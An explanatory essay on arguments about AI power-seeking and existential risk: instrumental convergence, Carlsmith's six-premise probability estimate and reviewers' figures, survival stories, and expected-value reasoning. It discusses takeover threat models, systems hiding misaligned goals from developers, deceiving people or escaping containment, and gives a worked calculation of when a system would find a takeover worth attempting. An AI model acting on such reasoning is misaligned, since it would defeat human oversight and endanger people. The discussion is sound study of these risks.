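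Gallow concedes more to the defenders than he thinks is justified. He grants that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, will have desires and that, without careful design, these would be like a random draw from all possible desires. He then asks what Sia would probably do if ideally rational.

If she faces a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options, or a series of choices, some patterns appear:

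- If the strengths of her desires follow a bell curve, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results averages out the good and the bad, so its value is less likely to be extreme, and the best option usually has an extreme value.
- She is more likely than not to keep her present desires in many decisions, since an agent with new desires might choose things that she doesn't want now.
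- She tends to make choices that give her more choices later. Suppose she can take one prize a day, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she takes the first only one time in five.

The last pattern resembles Turner's result, but Gallow shows that it isn't the same as a tendency to survive. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she lives, she gets the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. The case is artificial, because staying alive usually leaves an agent with more choices, not fewer. But that is an assumption about Sia's situation, and Gallow's point is that the argument needs such assumptions.

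The patterns can also conflict. A plan to gain power opens up more choices, which makes it more likely, but it is often less predictable, which makes it less likely. When a reader of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, raised a particular decision, Gallow replied that he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

An option may be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People picking a number between one and a billion prefer round numbers, so they are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will almost certainly choose neither. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false". He thinks we need empirical work on whether future systems will want anything, and if so, what.

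Other philosophers dispute even the part that he accepts. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if this is right, we can still predict that an agent which judges possible futures by its current goal will usually prefer those in which it keeps that goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines what it means to "promote" a goal, and argues that the existing accounts don't support a dangerous form of convergence.

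### The defenders' best case

Defenders don't have to claim that every possible agent would seek power. Carlsmith's claim, quoted in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), is that an agent already doing something unintended because of problematic objectives will generally have incentives to gain and keep power, other things being equal. The bank example doesn't count against this claim, because a person with Thorstad's values isn't that kind of agent. The argument then depends on how likely people are to build agents with problematic objectives, and on how problematic those objectives are.

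According to Thorstad, Leonard Dung argues in a similar way, as do Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. Their first premise is that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and their second is that such agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. One reason to expect misalignment is reward misspecification. For example, a system meant to learn to stack a red toy brick on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to turn the brick over instead. Another reason is that a goal that works in training may work badly elsewhere. An agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful went on to destroy the forests in new environments. Ngo and Bales add that developers may not notice such goals, because advanced systems are hard to interpret and a system with bad goals may have a reason to hide them.

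Thorstad agrees that systems will be somewhat misaligned, but says the second premise requires a system to give far too little weight to the badness of disempowering people, or to value something else enough that it could outweigh that badness. He doubts that we can extrapolate from the examples to misalignment this severe, because they involve very simple systems, and more capable systems trained in many environments should make fewer such mistakes.

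He is right that an upturned brick is poor evidence of a coming takeover. But a system could care a great deal about human control and still end it. If each additional unit of something is worth as much to the system as the last, without limit, a large enough amount will outweigh any fixed value it places on human control. A system whose goals have a ceiling would avoid this problem if it valued human control more than anything it could gain by ending it.

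Defenders can also question whether they need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit in Thorstad's form. He makes it a claim about a wide range of intelligent agents, but one sufficiently powerful system could be enough for a catastrophe, even if developers deploy thousands of systems and nearly all of them seek only modest amounts of power. This weaker claim about goals is easier to defend, but the rare system would then have to succeed against people and probably against the other systems too.

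Tarsney offers the most careful recent defence, in reply to Gallow and to Thorstad's 2024 paper. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that we know almost nothing about its goals. He treats every outcome as equally likely to be one the agent values, and he rules out no pattern of values except indifference between all outcomes. He says that an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of "lotteries", where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

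He then proves two main results. First, if one option makes available every lottery that another does, and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the option with more lotteries. Second, if an option extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk to get it. Survival usually meets the condition in the first result, because a living agent can do nothing and get whatever would have happened if it were dead.

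Gallow had warned that claims about power can become trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful only in the sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney has a fair answer, since his agents will give something up to gain power. Gallow also lets Sia care about which choice led to an outcome, so no two options ever lead to exactly the same outcome, whereas Tarsney's results about wider options require that some do. Tarsney's model therefore fits agents that care mainly about results, while Gallow's allows for an agent that would rather not gain power at all.

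Tarsney also proves that his approach has a limit. Suppose an agent must choose between two options, and there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets it rule out any one outcome, making the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent, with the rest equally likely. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with all the others prefers the first option, which guarantees that it avoids the outcome it hates. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance instead of about 11 percent. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose, and real choices often involve trade-offs like this one.

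The limit matters much less if a system has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney thinks most expected-utility maximisers would try for such power unless they already expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a great deal by trying. To illustrate the first exception with invented numbers, suppose a system values a successful takeover at 0.95 and a failed one at 0. If it expects 0.2 from cooperating with people, a takeover is worth attempting when the chance of success is above about 21 percent. If it expects 0.9, the chance must be above about 95 percent.

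### What would close the gap

To get from the usefulness of power to a likely attempt to disempower humanity, a defender would need to show that all of the following are likely to be true together:

1. Developers build a system that acts to bring about results in the wider world and plans far ahead.
2. Training leaves it with goals that give human control too little weight to stop it, and nobody corrects them in time.
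3. By the standard of those goals, it would do much better by taking over than by cooperating with people.
4. It expects a good enough chance of success to justify the costs and risks of trying.
5. To get the power it wants, it would have to take power away from people permanently.

These assumptions describe one system with a sufficient reason to seek power, so it no longer matters whether most possible agents would seek it. Whether the system would succeed is still an open question. Instrumental convergence gives some support to the third assumption, since power helps with so many goals, but little to the others.

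The fifth is easy to overlook. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and would all go along with anyone who asked for something else. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken it from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems might compete with people for electricity and computers, but it could have enough of both without controlling governments, unless it always sought more.

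The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a superintelligent agent that divides resources among the regions of a universe. As Thorstad explains, the agent prefers to drain resources from a region it is indifferent to if it can use them better elsewhere. Any people living in such a region would be in danger. But the model doesn't show that a trained system would be indifferent to people, and no theorem about power can show this without assumptions about how training shapes a system's goals.

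## Multiplying probabilities in Carlsmith's six-premise argument

No theorem can tell us whether AI systems will take control from people, but we can still try to estimate how likely it is. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), made the best-known attempt while working for Open Philanthropy. These are his six premises, each with his credence in it if the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

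1. **Timelines (65%).** It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.
2. **Incentives (80%).** People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It will be much harder to build systems of this kind that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
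4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth altogether.
5. **Disempowerment (40%).** This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.051, which Carlsmith rounded to 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He called the original figure "highly-unstable" and thought a reasonable range was 0.1 to 40 percent.

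Many AI systems of similar ability could together disempower humanity, so the argument doesn't require a single system that rules the world. Humans collectively have power over chimpanzees in the same way, though no one human rules them.

### Why the probabilities are conditional

To find the probability that two claims are both true, we multiply the probability of one by the probability of the other given the first. Carlsmith's 40 percent for Disempowerment is therefore its probability in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. His numbers for the first four premises give that world a 13.5 percent chance. If he had judged Disempowerment without assuming the earlier premises were true, he would have written about 5 percent (0.135 × 0.40) instead of 40. The total would then have been 0.7 percent, because he would have counted his doubts about the first four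 premises twice.

Assuming that the earlier premises are true can also change what we expect next. If AI systems have done that much damage, developers were probably careless or safety methods poor, which makes further failures more likely, though the damage would also have given people a very clear warning.

Carlsmith considers both effects. After a serious failure, companies might recall products and governments might agree on bans, much as nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. On the other hand, climate change is still getting worse, although a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Developers may also respond to a warning with the wrong fix. If they penalise a system for lying, they may only teach it to avoid the lies they would catch. Carlsmith used judgement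 rather than a formula to weigh these considerations and arrive at 40 percent.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. In May 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The table gives all the figures as percentages.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
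|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 (last three combined) | – | – | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| **Carlsmith (2021)** | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
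| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| **Superforecasters (2023)** | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

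Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a total almost four million times as high as Thorstad's. Thorstad's total is low mostly because of his numbers for two premises, Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment. It would rise from one in five million to about 0.7 percent if he used Carlsmith's 40 percent for each and kept his other numbers. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent.

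Reviewers with opposite opinions can also reach the same total. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and one of the anonymous reviewers both reached 2 percent. Wallace thought the systems probably wouldn't exist by 2070, but would almost certainly do great damage if they did exist and were hard to align. The anonymous reviewer was nearly sure the systems would exist, but thought people would probably prevent the damage. The two would disagree about almost any policy on AI.

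The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the early premises and much less worried about the later ones. Their figures for Timelines, Incentives and Alignment difficulty multiply to 42 percent, twice Carlsmith's 21 percent. Their figures for the other three premises multiply to 0.5 percent, about a fiftieth of his 25 percent. They evidently expected people to build dangerous systems but stop them in time. If Carlsmith used their figure for Disempowerment alone, his total would fall from 5 percent to 0.6 percent.

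He didn't move far toward the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how well their record carried over to questions about the distant future, and he had already accounted for the many thoughtful people who worry less than he does. When Good Judgment asked about a longer period, the superforecasters gave a 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2070.

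Most of the disagreement about Disempowerment concerns how well people would respond to early failures. Aschenbrenner expected correction to be fairly easy because people would have cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems. He made exceptions for cases where AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up the same deception for a long time. Kokotajlo thought there were many ways that people could get no suitable warning. The anonymous reviewer whose total was 2 percent rejected the comparison with climate change, since far fewer people could build advanced AI than can emit carbon dioxide.

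Soares explained his much higher numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. His argument required only that alignment be too difficult to finish between when one team builds a sufficiently capable system and when somebody deploys one, even if it wasn't extraordinarily difficult. He compared hoping that alignment will be easy to a programmer hoping that new code has no bugs. Carlsmith replied that he expected researchers to have years to work with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem, and that he expected ordinary delays before such systems were widely used. He guessed that he was somewhat more optimistic than Soares on many separate questions and that these differences added up.

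Some of the disagreement may be about words, since two reviewers who count different outcomes as disempowerment may give different probabilities even if they agree about what will happen. In his review, written on a form titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the AI researcher Ben Garfinkel complained that he couldn't tell which outcomes count. He asked about a world run by computer emulations of human minds. Carlsmith answered that it depends partly on whether emulations count as human and on whether people had chosen that world.

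Most of the Timelines estimates are also several years old, and AI has advanced quickly since. If Wallace raised his from 10 percent to 80 and changed nothing else, his total would rise to about 14 percent. But he might well change another estimate too. He suspected that nobody could build such systems without coming to understand their goals, and how developers built them would be evidence for or against that.

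### The multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo's figures multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. He and Soares both worried about what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky thinks that people can make almost any claim look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. His example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. A 50 percent chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2 percent chance overall, but he won the nomination the next year. One surprising result doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable, but the stages of a campaign are not independent, because a candidate who survives the first three is more likely to survive the rest.

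Carlsmith discusses three ways this kind of estimate can go wrong. When judging a later premise, people may fail to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that each extra premise lowers the product. And the conclusion may come true even if one of the premises is false.

An invented example shows how much the number of steps can matter. Anna thinks she is equally likely to be in a dangerous world, where alignment is hard and institutions are careless, or a safe world, where neither is true. She considers three claims: that developers will build misaligned systems, that these systems will do great harm, and that people will fail to correct them. In the dangerous world, each claim has a 90 percent chance of being true, regardless of whether the others are true. In the safe world, each has a 10 percent chance.

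Her beliefs imply that all three claims are true with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 36.5 percent. If she instead judges each claim separately, she gives each a 50 percent chance and multiplies the three together to get 12.5 percent. If she treats the first two claims as a single step, with a probability of 41 percent, and multiplies by 50 percent for the third, she gets 20.5 percent. Her total falls as she adds steps, even though her beliefs stay the same.

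| How Anna splits the question | Total if she forgets to update | Total if she updates |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Two steps | 20.5% | 36.5% |
| Three steps | 12.5% | 36.5% |

Anna forgets that the truth of one claim is evidence about which world she is in. If developers build misaligned systems, she should become 90 percent confident that the world is dangerous, and her probability of great harm should rise from 50 to 82 percent. If the harm then occurs, her probability of a failure to correct it should rise to 89 percent. Multiplying 0.50, 0.82 and 0.89 gives 36.5 percent again. So multiplication works if the conditional probabilities are right, but people have to raise the later ones by more than they may expect.

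Reluctance to assign high probabilities has a similar effect. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80 percent can't reach an overall probability above about 26 percent with six premises, or about 11 percent with ten, however strong the evidence.

Carlsmith tried to limit these errors by restating the argument with fewer premises and in a positive form, in which he estimated how likely things are to go well. He adjusted his probabilities until all the versions agreed. That makes his numbers consistent, but he could still have started from a total that was too low and adjusted everything else to fit it. He also points out that fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. People often overestimate how likely a vivid story about the future is, and listing the steps can correct that.

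Carlsmith accepts that his overall probability is a lower bound, even for catastrophes of the kind he describes. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. But he thinks such exceptions add only a little to the probability, and says he would worry much less, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false.

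### What has to go right

Soares also thought that Carlsmith was multiplying the wrong probabilities. Carlsmith lists things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but Soares thinks that many things must all go right for people to survive, and that we should therefore multiply the probabilities of those things instead.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made a similar complaint. He argued that when we ask only whether a catastrophe will happen, we tend to picture one system and forget how many developers there may be. He thought people should plan for AI the way players of strategy board games often do, by looking for "win conditions", positions from which they are likely to win. A win condition for AI might be an agreement among the leading developers to slow down while they use safer systems to watch for dangerous ones.

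Suppose there are ten developers, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of never deploying a system that could disempower humanity. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent, so the risk that at least one deploys such a system is about 65 percent. Someone who imagines a typical developer would estimate the risk at only 10 percent. A system that was deployed might still fail to disempower humanity, since the other developers' systems might help people defend themselves.

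Carlsmith replied that asking how likely people are to reach a good future is too broad, because it also depends on whether people would misuse safe AI and whether something else would destroy humanity first. Lifland answered that even someone who only wants to avoid obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them.

Lifland is right about that, but it doesn't follow that every estimate in Carlsmith's form is too low. Any set of consistent beliefs gives the same probability of catastrophe whether we list what must go wrong or what must go right. The choice of list affects what people remember to consider, but not whether one failure is enough for disaster. If a single deployed system could take over before anyone reacted, as Soares believes, survival requires every developer to be careful, but it requires much less if people can detect and contain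 most failures.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask sceptics to explain how humanity would survive. These three philosophers start from a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They describe four ways in which one of the premises could be false:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
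- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make them extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each story is a layer of safety, and humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where the first head means humanity survives. We estimate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

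The columns for the four layers show some of their invented estimates of the chance that each layer succeeds if the earlier ones fail.

| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
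| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

For example, the alignment fan multiplies 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 to get a 21.6 percent probability of destruction. The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so the pessimist's probability of destruction is 9<sup>4</sup>, or 6,561, times as high. The paper describes this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. The paper also puts the probability of destruction between 24 and 81 percent for someone who gives each layer between a 5 and a 25 percent chance of success, but the 24 is a slip in arithmetic and should be 32.

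Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. If we think there is an 80 percent chance that one of the two plateaus will save us, we can keep the total risk below 5 percent only by giving alignment and oversight together more than a 75 percent chance of success in the remaining cases. Cappelen and colleagues think that requires a lot of confidence, because each story faces its own difficulty. Companies are putting vast amounts of money and talent into making AI more capable, and a ban would have to hold in every country even though each could gain by breaking it. Powerful systems would compete with people for resources, and oversight would need to become more reliable as the systems became more powerful.

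We can't compare this 5 percent directly with Carlsmith's. He asked about the years to 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. They also define disaster more narrowly, excluding a future in which AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

The long period matters most for oversight. They expect the balance between safety and danger to fluctuate. Even if people are usually safe, humanity may have to survive many brief periods in which a new ability has developed faster than the methods for controlling it. If the risk were 0.1 percent a year, an invented figure, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 percent. Soares's point therefore applies within this layer, because oversight has to succeed repeatedly.

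The layers can also affect one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety device that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nobody dies, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. In this example, better oversight makes a cultural plateau less likely, so if we estimate each layer separately, the total may be wrong.

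The order of the argument makes a psychological difference. Someone who says "50 percent" when unsure will give Carlsmith's six premises a total of 1.6 percent and the four survival stories a total of 6.25. *The Economics of p(doom)* divides the question differently again. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has humanity survive an AI takeover only if the AI is both well aligned and willing to accept correction, so there are two routes to disaster:

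P(doom) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)p<sub>4</sub>

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the chance that transformative AI arrives and p<sub>2</sub> is the chance that it then takes over. The last two are the chances that it fails each of the two conditions. If all four are 50 percent, the total is 18.75 percent, three times the figure for the survival stories. The three arguments are about different events, so their totals don't contradict each other, but a person who answers "50 percent" to every question lets whoever wrote the argument determine the total.

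### A reply in *Philosophy of AI*

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published the paper and invited replies. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues haven't given a good reason to doubt the alignment story. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI systems to conflict with people, partly because developers will train the systems to promote some people's interests over others'. Svarc replies that countries also favor some people's interests, plan far ahead and fight one another, but that this alone doesn't make powerful countries likely to destroy humanity. We would also need to know how the conflict would lead to destruction, for instance through nuclear weapons and the sort of people who control them.

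Svarc also thinks that Cappelen and colleagues' examples of failed training are weak. They cite research on systems that learned the wrong goal even though they received correct feedback. In one case, a language model learned to ask the user at least one question before doing a sum, even when it already had all the information. Researchers had deliberately designed many of these cases to produce such errors, so they are weak evidence of how common the errors are. Cappelen and colleagues also rely on a list of alignment failures to criticise a current training method, but about half of the examples are older than the method.

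This reply is effective against the claim that great confidence in alignment would be unreasonable. It doesn't show that such confidence is justified, and Svarc doesn't say that it is. Someone who gives alignment a 90 percent chance of success and each of the other three layers a 10 percent chance must still put the risk at 7.3 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9). If the other layers have a 50 percent chance each, the risk is 1.25 percent. To bring the total well below 5 percent, a critic would have to defend more than one survival story or near certainty about a single one.

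The exchange also shows a weakness in asking the sceptic to explain how humanity will survive. Cappelen and colleagues think their approach shifts the burden of proof, because anyone who expects survival must rely on some assumption about how it will happen. They are right about the assumption, but anyone who thinks survival unlikely also needs a reason, since calling either outcome a "story" doesn't make it less likely.

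### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They think a government that restricts what people may do should be able to justify its forecast to those who doubt it. There is no set of similar cases from which to work out the chance that AI will destroy humanity, as an insurer can do by counting accidents among similar drivers. Nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the laws of physics that astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and they don't think putting a number on it makes it more trustworthy.

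They also doubt that a good forecasting record helps much. A forecaster who gives a 1 percent chance to events whose real chance is one in ten thousand will almost always see nothing happen, and the usual scoring rules will barely penalise the mistake. We would need very many similar forecasts to notice it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise finds no historical data behind these estimates and no standard method for making them. The reviews of Carlsmith's report also support Narayanan and Kapoor. The twelve reviewers' median estimate was about 3 percent, but their average was about 17 percent because a few gave very high figures. A regulator who needed one number would have no obvious reason to choose either. Carlsmith himself had doubts. His argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already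 worried about AI.

The usual reply is that people who avoid numbers still have to judge how likely things are. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked for rough probabilities because words like "plausible" and "significant risk" were even less informative. A reader might take "significant" to mean 1 percent or 40 percent. Carlsmith adds that our actions often amount to bets about the future, even if we haven't written down the odds. A government that declines to regulate advanced AI because the danger is speculative still relies on a view about how large the danger is, or at least about how bad it would be to be wrong.

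This is a good defence of stating probabilities, but it doesn't show that the total is reliable enough to use in a cost-benefit calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that governments always act under uncertainty and still object to a law whose justification depends on the risk being 10 percent rather than 0.1 percent. Their objection is weaker against measures that make sense at either level of risk, such as requiring developers to report serious failures.

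Such reports would also help with the premises the reviewers disagree about most. Carlsmith wrote that if early systems lied to people, broke out of contained environments or gained unauthorised access to resources, that would be important evidence of how well developers had aligned them. If developers fixed the causes and the failures stopped, people would have some reason to lower their probability for Disempowerment, but they would first have to rule out that the systems had become better at hiding their behaviour.

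## Expected value when the stakes are enormous

Some philosophers think governments don't need to settle whether the risk from AI is 10 percent or 0.1 percent, because so much is at stake that even a tiny reduction would be worth a great deal. They reason from expected value. If an act could have outcomes with values *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and these outcomes have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, then:

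Expected value = *p*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + …

An act with a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 10 lives. That makes it as good as an act that is certain to save 10. Few people object to this reasoning when the numbers are ordinary, but it becomes controversial when the probability is tiny and the value is enormous.

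### Bostrom's calculation

In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom supposed that humanity never leaves Earth and that a billion people live here at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then save an expected 10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives, or 100 million, even though the reduction is far too small for anyone to detect. Bostrom considered these assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

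The multiplication is correct, but the result depends on four assumptions:

- **The future will be very large.** If only 30 billion people are still to be born, the same reduction is worth 300 lives.
- **The reduction lasts.** Preventing a catastrophe this century secures all 10<sup>16</sup> lives only if nothing else destroys humanity in the next billion years.
- **Future people count equally.** If we discounted lives by 1 percent a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for less than a twenty-thousandth of a life today. Some philosophers also deny that creating happy people makes the world better. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, the reduction is worth about 80 lives.
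- **Tiny probabilities get no special treatment.** A chance of 10<sup>−8</sup> counts for exactly a hundred-millionth as much as a certainty.

### Greaves and MacAskill's case for longtermism

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill generalized this kind of reasoning in *The case for strong longtermism* (2019), which argues that in a wide class of decisions, the option with the best expected effects on the very long-run future is the best option overall. They start from how early in history we may be. Recorded history goes back about 5,000 years, while a typical mammal species lasts around a million. With ten billion lives per century, another million years would add 10<sup>14</sup> lives. They also estimate that the solar system could support 10<sup>27</sup> future lives and the Milky Way 10<sup>36</sup>.

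Thornley's *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism* explains that the original paper defends one version of its thesis about which acts have the most value and another about what people ought to do. The second doesn't follow automatically from the first, because many people think we may sometimes do less than the most good possible. To get from the first to the second, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) argue in *The moral case for long-term thinking* that we are required to help when the benefits are large and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small.

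One of their examples is the search for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s, which they estimate had an expected cost of fourteen cents per life saved. A similar calculation for AI would rely on much less reliable inputs, because people disagree about how large the risk is and which research would reduce it.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Yudkowsky gave the name "Pascal's mugging" to a problem that Bostrom later presented as a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to give him extra days of happy life in return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pascal values his wallet at ten happy days and thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion (10<sup>−15</sup>) that the mugger will deliver. The mugger offers 10<sup>18</sup> happy days. The offer is worth 1,000 days in expectation,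 so Pascal should hand over the wallet. If he becomes more sceptical, the mugger can offer more days.

Pascal could reply that he believes a stranger less the more the stranger promises. This protects him only if his credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and it's hard to say why it always should.

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that, for any certain benefit, a gamble with any probability of winning above zero is better if the prize is large enough. Expected-value reasoning is fanatical if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. The three main responses each have a drawback.

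Pascal could ignore very small probabilities, treating anything below one in a million as zero. But suppose that not wearing a seat belt adds a one in five million chance of dying to each trip a driver takes. Under this rule she would ignore the danger every time, although over 50,000 trips it adds up to about 1 percent. Whether the probability falls below the threshold depends on whether we consider one trip or a lifetime of driving, and the rule doesn't specify which to use.

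**One response is to put a ceiling on value.** Suppose a population of *N* happy people has a value of *N* ÷ (1 + *N*/10<sup>11</sup>). Small populations then count almost in full, but no population is worth more than 100 billion lives. Bostrom's reduction in risk would be worth about 1,000 lives instead of 100 million. But if 10<sup>16</sup> happy people lived on distant planets, saving another billion people on Earth would add only a tenth of a life's worth of value. It seems wrong that the existence of people so far away should make a rescue here almost worthless.

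One response is to accept the result. Pascal then gives up his wallet, and a government could abandon a hospital for a project with a tiny chance of a huge payoff. Infinite values make matters worse. If any chance of an infinite good has infinite expected value, then two acts that might produce it count as equally good, even if one is a million times more likely to succeed.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed why it is hard to find a comfortable position between these. In their argument, someone starts with a guaranteed benefit and is offered a series of trades, each of which lowers her chance of winning by 1 percent of its current level but makes the prize ten times as large. Each trade looks attractive, but after 1,375 of them her chance of winning anything is below one in a million. To avoid preferring that final gamble to the guaranteed benefit, she can refuse some trade no matter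 how much larger the prize, which treats a slight fall in probability as more important than any gain. Or she can deny that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

This problem affects the case for AI risk only where that case relies on very small probabilities of enormous gains. Nobody has to solve it to decide whether a 10 percent risk of catastrophe matters. An argument that relies on a very small probability is better than an argument from mere possibility only if there is some evidence for the probability.

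### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad criticises the astronomical figures without rejecting expected value or the view that future people count equally. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he describes three errors that inflate the estimated value of reducing existential risk: errors about how risk accumulates, what happens if other dangers remain, and how many people will be born.

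The first error is to overlook that humanity faces a risk of extinction in every century. If that risk is always *r*, humanity has a (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup> chance of surviving *N* centuries. Summing these chances over all *N* ≥ 1 gives the expected number of further centuries, (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is only four if the risk is 20 percent per century.

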